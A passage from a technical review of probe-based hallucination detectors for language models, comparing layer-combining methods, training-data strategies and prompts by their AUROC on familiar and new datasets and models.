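Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed the training labels. The usual method labels each question 0 or 1, depending on whether the model's most likely answer is wrong. They instead sampled ten answers per question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, which they call a soft target. If the model's true error rate on a question is p, the share of wrong answers in N independent samples has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.14 for p = 0.7 and N = 10.

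ACT-ViT, introduced in *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), reads across both layers and tokens. It treats an answer's grid of hidden states as an image, with each hidden state as a pixel. It first shrinks the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens, mainly by keeping the largest values within each group of neighbouring layers. A linear map called an adapter then converts the hidden states to a standard length. Each language model has its own adapter, so one detector can learn from several models. Finally, the method cuts the grid into rectangular patches, and a transformer combines them into one score.

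LOTUS, from Sharma and colleagues, ignores the order of the tokens. For each of nine layers and each number in the hidden state, it records the largest value across the answer's tokens, as well as the 5th and 95th percentiles. It also records these percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. Every answer, whatever its length, therefore produces three tables of fixed size. LOTUS compresses each table X with

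G = UₗᵀXU_f

where the columns of Uₗ are four or five common patterns across layers, and those of U_f are 64 common patterns across the numbers in a hidden state. It chooses the patterns that preserve the most variation in the training answers, without using labels. The compressed tables contain 896 numbers in total, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, uses them to classify the answer.

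CHARM, from Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, turns the text into a network of tokens. It links a token to an earlier one if any attention head gives the earlier token a weight above 0.05. Each token starts with the attention weights it gives itself and, optionally, its hidden state at one layer. In each round of message passing, every token updates its vector using the tokens it links to:

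new hᵢ = up(hᵢ, Σⱼ msg(hᵢ, hⱼ, aᵢⱼ))

Here aᵢⱼ contains the link's attention weights and a marker for whether token j is in the prompt or the answer, and up and msg are small neural networks. Frasca and colleagues prove that, for texts of limited length, one round can approximate the ratios Lookback Lens uses as closely as desired.

### Results on familiar data

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* gives the clearest comparison of ways to combine layers, using the paired-example setting. The table shows its averages over three models and three datasets.

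| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of linear probes at all layers | 0.944 |
| Linear probe, best layer in hindsight | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix does as well as a probe on the best layer, and the user doesn't need to know which layer that is. It scores 0.013 higher than a probe on the middle layer and adds about 35 seconds of computing.

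Averaging the probes from five layers barely beats the best layer (0.954 against 0.952), probably because probes at neighbouring layers make similar mistakes. If five equally good probes have noise with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the noise by ρ + (1 − ρ)/5. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier, the small improvement implies a correlation of about 0.97. The real correlation may be lower, since the other four layers are slightly worse than the best one.

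CLAP did worse than a probe at the middle layer, so learning how to weight the layers doesn't always help. However, the comparison put CLAP at some disadvantage. Suresh and colleagues designed it for answers that models write themselves, and it trained on two-thirds of the data in each round, while the other methods trained on four-fifths.

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models' own answers to trivia questions and yes-or-no reasoning questions. They labelled trivia answers by word overlap with the reference answer and reasoning answers by the final yes or no. On the models' most likely answers, CLAP scored between 0.001 and 0.025 higher than a linear probe on the last layer. Judging by the table above, the last layer is a weak baseline.

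ACT-ViT has a larger advantage over probes at fixed positions. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested three models on five datasets and labelled answers by comparing them with reference answers. They trained probes on the first three and last three tokens of each answer. ACT-ViT scored an average of 0.028 higher than the probe at the best of these six positions across the 15 pairs of model and dataset, and it did worse in only one pair.

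None of these positions is the exact answer token, where probes often work best. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested probes on that token with the same chat version of Mistral-7B and five datasets. The table compares the results, although each paper generated and sampled its own answers.

| Dataset | Best of six fixed positions | ACT-ViT | Probe at the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
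| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with passages | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Movies | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

ACT-ViT comes close to the exact-answer probe on four of the five datasets without needing another program to find the answer. This is useful in practice, but the similar results suggest that much of ACT-ViT's advantage comes from locating information that a simple probe could also use. More input isn't enough by itself. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave an ordinary neural network the same shrunken grid as one long list of numbers, the network often did worse than the linear probes.

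The LOTUS results give even less reason to think that combining layers adds information. On TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with a version that used only the best single layer, also compressed to 896 numbers. Averaged over two models, LOTUS scored 0.868 and the single-layer version scored 0.867. LOTUS's main advantage over this version is that its compression needs less than a quarter as many fitted parameters.

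LOTUS still depends on the choice of layers. Sharma and colleagues used layers 15 to 23 for both models, but LOTUS did better on Llama-3.1-8B with earlier layers. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC rose from 0.894 with the standard layers to 0.916 with layers 3 to 11. On TyDiQA-GP, it rose from 0.825 to 0.856 with layers 7 to 15.

For probes that run before the model answers, weighting the prompt tokens made a bigger difference. Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five models on questions with accompanying passages. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was close enough to it in both wording and meaning. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

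| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention probe, usual labels | Attention probe, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The linear probe averaged the hidden states of all the prompt tokens in the last layer. Most probes used before the model answers read only the last prompt token. That may work better than averaging when the prompt includes a long passage, so the benefit of attention may be smaller than it appears in the table. Soft targets raised the averages further, although two of the five models had the same HotpotQA score with both kinds of label.

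The improvements did not extend to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe scored 0.74 with the usual labels and 0.57 with soft targets, compared with 0.69 for the linear probe. For Qwen2.5-3B, the attention probe with the usual labels scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

Attention over tokens also does not determine which layer to use. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained the soft-target probe at the first layer, the last layer and three in between. The best layer varied with the model and dataset, though the intermediate layers were consistently among the best.

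Frasca and colleagues found that, on familiar data, CHARM scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the best alternative for film casts, pronoun questions and mathematics. Retraining the detector without the links between tokens lowered its score from 0.754 to 0.708 for unsupported words in news summaries, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 for mathematics. The links therefore seem more useful for checking an answer against a source than for finding errors in calculations.

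### Results on new datasets

Only three of the six designs have been through a test on data from a different dataset, and two through a test on a different language model:

| Detector | New dataset | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | Not tested | Not tested |
| CLAP | Tested between sets of factual questions | Not tested |
| Attention probe with soft targets | Not tested | Not tested |
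| ACT-ViT | Tested, with other models' answers to the same dataset in training | Tested, with labels from the new model |
| LOTUS | Not tested | Tested, without labels from the new model |
| CHARM | Tested between questions and summaries | Not tested |

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* applied LayerMix to 25 models, but trained it separately for each one. According to the paper, moving to a new dataset would require some labelled examples from it, because the mean-shift directions differ so much between datasets.

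Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on 20 combinations of training and test datasets. The datasets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of questions about which country a city is in, players' dates of birth and film casts. They compared CLAP with four ways of using separate linear probes at every layer. The table gives the average percentage change in AUROC from using CLAP instead.

| Model | Last layer | Best layer in validation | Most confident layer for each answer | Majority vote of all layers |
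|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | +4.9% | +2.1% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | +0.9% | +1.4% | +1.1% | +1.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | +5.1% | +1.3% | −1.8% | +5.2% |
| Gemma 2B | +6.3% | +3.6% | +1.4% | +3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.4% | −1.6% | −2.2% | +5.9% |

CLAP usually helped, but for Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model, it did worse than two of the simpler methods. Percentage changes also don't show whether a detector is accurate enough to use. For Llama 7B, CLAP trained on TriviaQA scored 0.820 on TriviaQA but only 0.574 on the city questions. When trained on Natural Questions, it scored 0.558 on the city questions. At scores this low, a 2% improvement adds only about 0.01.

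These two scores are close to chance, although Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLAP remains highly reliable outside its training data. All five datasets test factual recall, so we would expect better transfer even if each kind of task has its own signal. A detector that joined compressed hidden states from every layer, without attention between them, scored 0.567 to 0.570 on the first of these transfers and 0.532 to 0.544 on the second. The ICR Probe, which also reads every layer, transferred similarly poorly from SQuAD to TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B.

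Frasca and colleagues tested how well CHARM transfers between document-based questions and news summaries, in both directions. They used Llama-2-7B, took the labels for unsupported text from Chuang and colleagues, and scored individual tokens. The table includes the lookback ratios from Lookback Lens and a linear probe on layer 24.

| Detector | Questions → questions | Summaries → questions | Summaries → summaries | Questions → summaries |
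|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.748 | 0.655 | 0.754 | 0.641 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| Linear probe | 0.730 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.634 |

CHARM was the best detector on familiar data in both cases, but the ratios transferred better from questions to summaries. CHARM did slightly better from summaries to questions. CHARM can compute something close to those ratios, so a lack of information can't explain why it transferred less well to summaries. Training on questions probably led it to use other features that helped less on summaries.

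The results for ACT-ViT look stronger. Bar-Shalom and colleagues held out one of their 15 combinations of model and dataset at a time and trained on the other 14. ACT-ViT did better than the best detector based on output probabilities on 13 of the 15 held-out combinations.

However, the held-out dataset wasn't completely new to the detector. When the researchers held out Mistral's film-review answers, for example, they still trained on Llama's and Qwen's answers in the same task. ACT-ViT could therefore learn what wrong answers to film-review prompts look like and apply this to Mistral through its adapter. A stricter test would remove a dataset for all three models.

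ACT-ViT's gains also depend on the baseline. The largest, about 0.37, was on Mistral's film reviews, where the best output-based detector scored only 0.57. But *LLMs Know More Than They Show* got 0.87 on that task using just the lowest output score within the exact answer. Many earlier studies applied an ordinary probe to another dataset from the same model, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out transferred probes because they consider this test impossible for standard probes. Without that comparison, the test can't show whether reading the whole grid improved transfer.

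ACT-ViT reduced the number of labels needed for a new dataset. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues retrained only its adapter on 1,000 labelled Mistral answers to HotpotQA questions, the detector did better than an ordinary probe trained on 10,000.

### Results on new language models

A detector that compresses every model's hidden states to the same size can be moved to a new model only if the compressed numbers mean the same thing in both models. To align these numbers for LOTUS, Sharma and colleagues had two models read the same answers, then fitted a linear map from the new model's 896 numbers to the old model's. Fitting the map requires no correctness labels, and afterwards only the new model has to run. The table gives the AUROC on the new model.

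| Transfer | Dataset | Trained on the new model | Moved, with the map | Moved, without the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen → Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama → Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama → Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

With the map, the detector scored only 0.02 to 0.06 lower than one trained on the new model's labels. It also separated correct from wrong answers to the same question, with within-question AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.85, so it wasn't relying only on question difficulty. But the dataset stayed the same in each test, so these results don't show whether the detector transfers to a new task.

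Bar-Shalom and colleagues needed labels to test ACT-ViT on a new model. They trained it on two models, fixed everything except the adapters, and trained a new adapter on the third model's labelled answers to each dataset. The resulting detector beat the ordinary probes in 13 of 15 cases. A fairer comparison is with a complete ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the same labelled answers, and the reused detector scored only 0.003 higher than that on average. With this many labels, training on the other two models added almost nothing.

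### Why avoiding the choice of layer is not enough

A simple example shows how reading more layers can improve a detector on familiar data without making it the best choice for a new task. Suppose one layer carries a signal that works on both the training benchmark and a new task, with the averages for correct and wrong answers 1.5 standard deviations apart. Another layer carries a cue that exists only in the benchmark, where the averages are 2 standard deviations apart. If the noise in the two layers is independent, the best detector for the benchmark gives them weights in the ratio 1.5 to 2. The earlier normal-distribution formula then gives these AUROCs:

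| Layers used | Training benchmark | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layer with the shared signal | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Only the layer with the benchmark cue | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.74 |

A researcher with labels only from the benchmark would choose the detector that reads both layers. On the new task, it does much better than a probe that uses only the cue, but worse than one that uses only the shared signal. The researcher can't tell this from the benchmark labels, because both layers help to predict them. Averaging the five LayerMix layers reduces noise that differs between them, but if they all carry the same cue, their average carries it too.

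Training ACT-ViT on all 15 combinations of model and dataset together beat separate training in 12 of them, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared signal. But training on more data could help in other ways, for example by teaching the detector where in an answer to look. And when Sharma and colleagues tested joint training, it lowered ACT-ViT's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 in all four combinations they tried.

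The transfer tests in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* are the strongest evidence that the choice of layer and token isn't the main obstacle. Ordinary probes transferred poorly between tasks that required different skills, even though the researchers had chosen the best layer and token for each test dataset. A detector that finds the right position automatically would make that choice unnecessary, but wouldn't by itself fix the poor transfer.

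## Whether different training data, labels and prompts improve transfer

Other methods change the data, labels or prompt in an attempt to stop a probe from learning cues that exist only in its training data.

### Training on many datasets

The largest attempt is still the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested them on the other three: short factual questions, news summaries, and completing a story or sentence. They used both correct and wrong answers for every dataset. Where a dataset came without wrong answers, they mostly used GPT-4 Turbo to write convincing ones. Their probes read the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token, and transferred at least 3 percentage points better than probes that read hidden states.

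The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, where guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the results of training the whole language model, instead of a probe, to judge answers.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean-shift direction | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% | 56.5% |
| 41 datasets for other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
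| The same, plus other datasets for the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 76.1% |
| The same, plus the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% | 85.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Both probes also beat asking the model whether each answer was correct, which scored 64.8%, though on the 13-billion-parameter Llama the better probe was only 1.2 points ahead.

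Liu and colleagues see this as support for a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary that separates correct from wrong answers in every task. The second row is good evidence that tasks share something. The third row is evidence against the view that each kind of task has its own signal. If that view were right, adding other datasets for the same task should have helped a lot, but it barely changed the averages.

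Adding the test dataset itself helped logistic regression much more. The largest gain was on XSum, a set of news summaries, where accuracy rose from 66% to 90%. This gain seems specific to the dataset rather than to summarising in general, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false summaries and the probe may have learned to recognise its style. The same cue could explain some of the transfer between tasks, since GPT-4 Turbo also wrote false answers for the training datasets.

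Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, reported larger gains from only three training datasets. They used supplied answers to TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). Before training each probe, they reduced the hidden states to the five directions that varied most closely with the training labels. On Qwen2-7B, this step alone raised AUROC for transfer from TruthfulQA by 0.10 to 0.14. The table gives AUROC, with the last two columns averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

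| Model | TruthfulQA → TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA → other datasets | Three datasets → the one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They are smaller than the other models and the only ones without chat training, so it is unclear which difference explains their small gains. The size of some gains is also uncertain. For Qwen2-1.5B, the paper's separate scores for the three datasets average 0.65, not 0.53, which would reduce the gain from 0.32 to 0.20.

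A more basic weakness of the comparison is that TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor dataset to train on. Its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which a model may rate as highly as the correct answers. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each supplied answer was correct, its probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on the other three datasets. On those three, the model's confidence predicts correctness very well, and a probe trained on any of them could learn to detect that confidence. The gain may therefore come from better training data rather than more varied data. Training on SciQ alone and testing on CommonsenseQA would help distinguish the two explanations.

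The averages also leave out HaluEval, where transfer from TruthfulQA was worst, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98, so Cho and colleagues conclude that a correctness signal exists there but points in a different direction from the one in TruthfulQA. That may be right, but the probes could also have scored this high by detecting a cue in the wording of HaluEval's supplied answers.

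These gains seem to conflict with the results of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes still did much worse on a seventh dataset after training on six others. The kinds of task may well explain the difference, but the number of datasets can't, since three were enough in *The Confidence Manifold*. Those three datasets were all about facts or common sense, whereas Azizian and colleagues tested transfer between general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They also used answers that the models wrote themselves.

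The results conflict partly because the studies define success differently. Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target dataset. The logistic regression probe trained on 41 datasets also fell short of that standard, by 10 percentage points.

### Why adding tasks helps less and less

In the simple geometric model from earlier sections, a probe trained on several tasks averages their correctness directions. This suggests a limit on how much training on a mixture of tasks can improve transfer. The table shows the model's results for a case where a component common to all tasks makes up 20% of the squared length of each task's direction, and a probe trained on the new task itself would have an AUROC of 0.92.

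| Training tasks | Cosine with the new task | AUROC on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 41 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.74 |

The first ten tasks provide about three-quarters of the possible gain. After that, the shared part dominates the average, and its small size limits further gains.

A shared fraction of 20% is a guess, but not a pessimistic one. In the simple model, the shared fraction equals the cosine between two tasks' correctness directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared these directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

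The model also roughly matches the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured with a logistic regression probe. It predicts 84% on the training task, and their probe scored 82% on TruthfulQA when trained on it. On new tasks, the model predicts 58% after training on one task and 65% after training on 14, while their probe scored 54% when trained only on TruthfulQA and 69% when trained on 14 tasks. But the model can't produce the rise from 0.66 to 0.905 that Cho and colleagues found for Qwen2-7B with three training datasets. This is another sign that the datasets they added were much closer to the test data than TruthfulQA was.

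This idealised calculation assumes that all tasks are equally unrelated. Real tasks come in families, so a probe can do much better on a new task that resembles one of its training tasks. A trained probe can also give less weight to directions that help on only some datasets, which a plain average can't do.

### Balancing the labels

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove confounders without adding datasets. They took a model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each one, and trained a probe to predict whether that word was right about the answer. This gives four cases, which were equally common in the training data:

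| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Fits |
| Correct | False | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | True | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | False | Fits |

If correct answers tend to be shorter, an ordinary probe could score well by detecting length. Here, half the short answers have the label "fits" and half don't, so neither length alone nor the added word alone predicts the label.

The probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state at the added word. The table compares its AUROC with that of a standard probe, the same kind of network trained on correct and wrong answers at the last answer token. Both were trained only on TriviaQA.

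| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Usual | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Usual | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Usual | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

For Gemma, the balanced probe scored 0.01 lower than the usual probe on TriviaQA but 0.09 and 0.11 higher on the two new datasets, as we would expect if the usual probe had relied partly on cues specific to TriviaQA. Llama shows the same pattern, with smaller gains on the new datasets and a larger loss on TriviaQA. Qwen doesn't fit the pattern, because its balanced probe did slightly worse on PopQA. The balanced probe did do better on HaluEval, but Qwen's usual probe was already weak on TriviaQA, so that gain may just reflect a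 better probe.

Balancing doesn't block every shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could predict "fits" for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and "doesn't fit" otherwise. It would be right 70% of the time using only the answer's length and the added word. A neural network can learn this kind of combination, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have done so.

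A linear probe can't combine two separate features in this way, so it can succeed only if the language model has already computed something about how the word relates to the answer. The linear probes are therefore safer evidence, though weaker detectors. The type of linear probe that did best on TriviaQA scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA.

The experiment also changed the labels and the probed token at the same time. Adding "True" after an answer may make the model evaluate the answer in a way it otherwise wouldn't, which could improve transfer even with the usual labels. Training a probe with the usual labels at the added word would show how much the new labels contribute.

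The probes also depend on the added word. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the balanced neural networks to the last token of the answer, with no word added, the network for Gemma still scored 0.703, but those for Llama and Qwen did not do significantly better than chance. This matters little in practice because adding a word takes very little extra work, but it means that the Llama and Qwen probes hadn't found a signal that exists in the same form at the end of the answer.

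A further test on Gemma shows that results on familiar data can mislead. In this test, the neural-network probe used only the directions in which the training hidden states varied most. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.719 on TriviaQA but from 0.653 to 0.585 on PopQA. With 16 directions, the probe still scored 0.688 on TriviaQA but was no better than chance on PopQA. Cho and colleagues found that using only five directions improved transfer, which is compatible with the Gemma result because they used the labels to choose their directions.

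All three datasets contain short factual questions, so none of these tests shows that balanced labels help a probe transfer to a new kind of task.

### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

A probe can also avoid correctness labels altogether. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict how much a model's answers to a question would vary in meaning. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and computed their semantic entropy

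H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with the kth meaning. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. They then divided the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the cut-off that kept the values within each group closest to that group's average.

The probe is a logistic regression that predicts "high" or "low" from one hidden state of a single answer. Only the training labels require sampling, so running the finished probe takes no more compute than running any other. It also requires no reference answers.

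The researchers compared how well entropy probes and ordinary correctness probes detected wrong answers on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biology dataset BioASQ. They identified wrong answers by word overlap with the reference for short answers and with GPT-4 for full sentences. On familiar data, the two kinds of probe differed by less than 0.03 AUROC on average. On new datasets, the entropy probes scored higher by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 for full sentences, but they still did worse than sampling ten answers to each new question.

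The paper describes the transfer test in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear how varied the training data were. According to the text, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but according to a caption, it was trained on all the datasets except the one used for testing.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from hidden states than correctness, which depends on outside facts and imperfect labels. In support of this, they found that probes predicted entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness. The second is that a probe trained on correctness labels is more likely to learn features of the dataset, such as which subjects the model is good at.

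Entropy labels have confounders too. Many BioASQ questions have a yes-or-no answer, which limits how much the answers can vary in meaning, and the researchers suspect that probes for Llama-2-7B predicted entropy well on this dataset by recognising such questions. More reassuringly, when they added a helpful passage to TriviaQA questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy predictions also fell, although its training data had included no passages.

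The method is limited because every answer to a question gets the same label. This does not train the probe to separate a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question, or to flag a mistake that the model would repeat every time. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on entropy failed to separate correct from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, but they give no score for these probes. Semantic entropy scored only 0.58 there. TruthfulQA is a hard test for any measure of uncertainty, and using supplied answers makes it harder, since the model's uncertainty concerns what it would say itself.

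*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines both signals by feeding an entropy score and the output of a trained correctness probe into a second logistic regression. This could catch confident errors, but the correctness probe again needs labelled answers and so risks learning features of the dataset.

Comparing published scores requires knowing how each probe was trained. Li, Fang and colleagues trained the "Semantic Entropy Probe" in their *OpenHalDet* benchmark to distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones. This makes it an ordinary correctness probe, so its results don't show whether predicting entropy improves transfer.

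### Prompts that ask about truth

The remaining approach uses a prompt to change the hidden states given to the probe. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, argue that hidden states normally contain a lot of information about a text's subject, because the model needs it to predict the next word. If the prompt asks whether a statement is true, the next word depends on the answer, so truth should have a larger and more consistent effect on the hidden states.

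They tested this on Azaria and Mitchell's six topics, using the last token in the final layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a prompt, the cosine similarity between the topics' mean-shift directions averaged 0.46. Adding the question "Is the above statement correct?" raised the average to 0.79.

Transfer between topics also improved with a similar question. When SAPLMA, the early neural-network probe, was trained on one topic and tested on the others, its average accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. A much simpler probe that used only the mean-shift direction improved from 56% to 75%.

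The researchers wrote the first version of the question and used GPT-4o to produce ten variants. They chose the variant for which truth accounted for the largest share of the variation in the hidden states, measured with labels from all six topics. Those labels would not be available for a truly new topic, but using them probably made little difference. With the mean-shift probe, all ten variants scored between 69% and 77%, compared with 56% without a question, and the chosen variant came third.

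Including the question also reduced the dependence on layers. SAPLMA scored 66% at the final layer and 58% at the middle layer without the question, compared with 77% and 79% with it.

Changes in grammar were harder. The table gives SAPLMA's accuracy after training only on affirmative statements.

| Test statements | 7B, no question | 7B, with question | 13B, no question | 13B, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
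| Negated | 49% | 73% | 52% | 74% |
| Joined with "and" | 52% | 75% | 68% | 81% |
| Joined with "or" | 50% | 53% | 52% | 57% |

The question recovers much of the accuracy lost on negated statements without any negated training data. But accuracy is still well below the 94% that *Truth is Universal* reached with a different model by training on both affirmative and negated statements, and the question does little for statements joined with "or". When researchers know which feature will change, adding examples of it to the training data seems to work better than using a prompt.

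An alternative to the probe is to let the model answer the question. Checking whether "Yes" or "No" was more probable gave 62% accuracy for the 7B model, compared with 77% for the probe. This comparison is somewhat unfair because a model that leans towards "Yes" would score badly with a fixed cut-off even if its probabilities ranked the statements well. The researchers didn't adjust the cut-off or report an AUROC.

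The gains were smaller on answers the model wrote itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 7B model answer TruthfulQA questions, and labelled the answers using BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. They trained the probes on the first fifth of the questions and tested them on the rest, which cover different categories. The prompt question raised SAPLMA's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, to between 0.69 and 0.72, depending on how similar an answer had to be to count as correct. The mean-shift probe gained 0.12 to 0.18 and ended at about the same level.

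This is a change of subject within one dataset, so it doesn't show that a prompt would help a probe move from trivia to mathematics. Poulis and colleagues came closer to testing that. They found that a similar question made probes trained on arithmetic work almost perfectly on simple facts, but all their statements were supplied to the model rather than generated by it. The method also takes more computation than an ordinary probe, because the language model has to process each answer a second time inside the new prompt.

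## Whether hidden states add to what outputs or another model reveal

Larger datasets, balanced labels and prompts are all ways to extract more information from the generating model's hidden states. But a probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty that the model's output probabilities also show. It could also rely on features of the text that any capable model would pick up, in which case another model's hidden states should work just as well. The probe might still be a useful detector in either case, but it would be weak evidence that a model can detect its own errors.

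### Adding hidden states to a strong output baseline

Most studies compare a probe with one or two simple output scores. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a much stronger baseline. To build the baseline, they trained a logistic regression on each of five kinds of information: the chosen answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and confidence signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. They trained another logistic regression to combine the five scores, then added a sixth score from a linear probe 70% of the way through the model.

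Both tasks concerned cybersecurity. In the open-ended one, models read a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and gave its catalogue number. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong entry counted as correct. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
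|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full reply in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

In the paper's headline results, adding hidden states raises AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice. Most of that tenfold difference arises because the open-ended baseline is already close to the maximum. Its AUROC of 0.971 means that it misranks 2.9% of the pairs of wrong and correct answers, and adding hidden states removes about 14% of those errors. On multiple choice, adding hidden states removes 16% to 17% of the errors when the baseline includes the full reply.

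The open-ended baseline is strong partly because the same invented catalogue numbers appear in the training and test sets. For Qwen, a classifier using only the catalogue numbers the model had given scored 0.983, presumably by memorising the fake ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about open-ended answers in general.

On multiple choice, the probe alone did slightly better than the full baseline and didn't need repeated samples. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the confidence signals, the baseline fell to about 0.56 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.26 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama.

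### When output confidence beats a probe

*Detection Without Correction* compared probes with a simple measure of confidence, the probability a model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length. It tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions and counted an answer as correct if it matched a reference answer apart from case, punctuation and articles. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Best probe | Output confidence | Probe before the answer |
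|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M parameters) | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |
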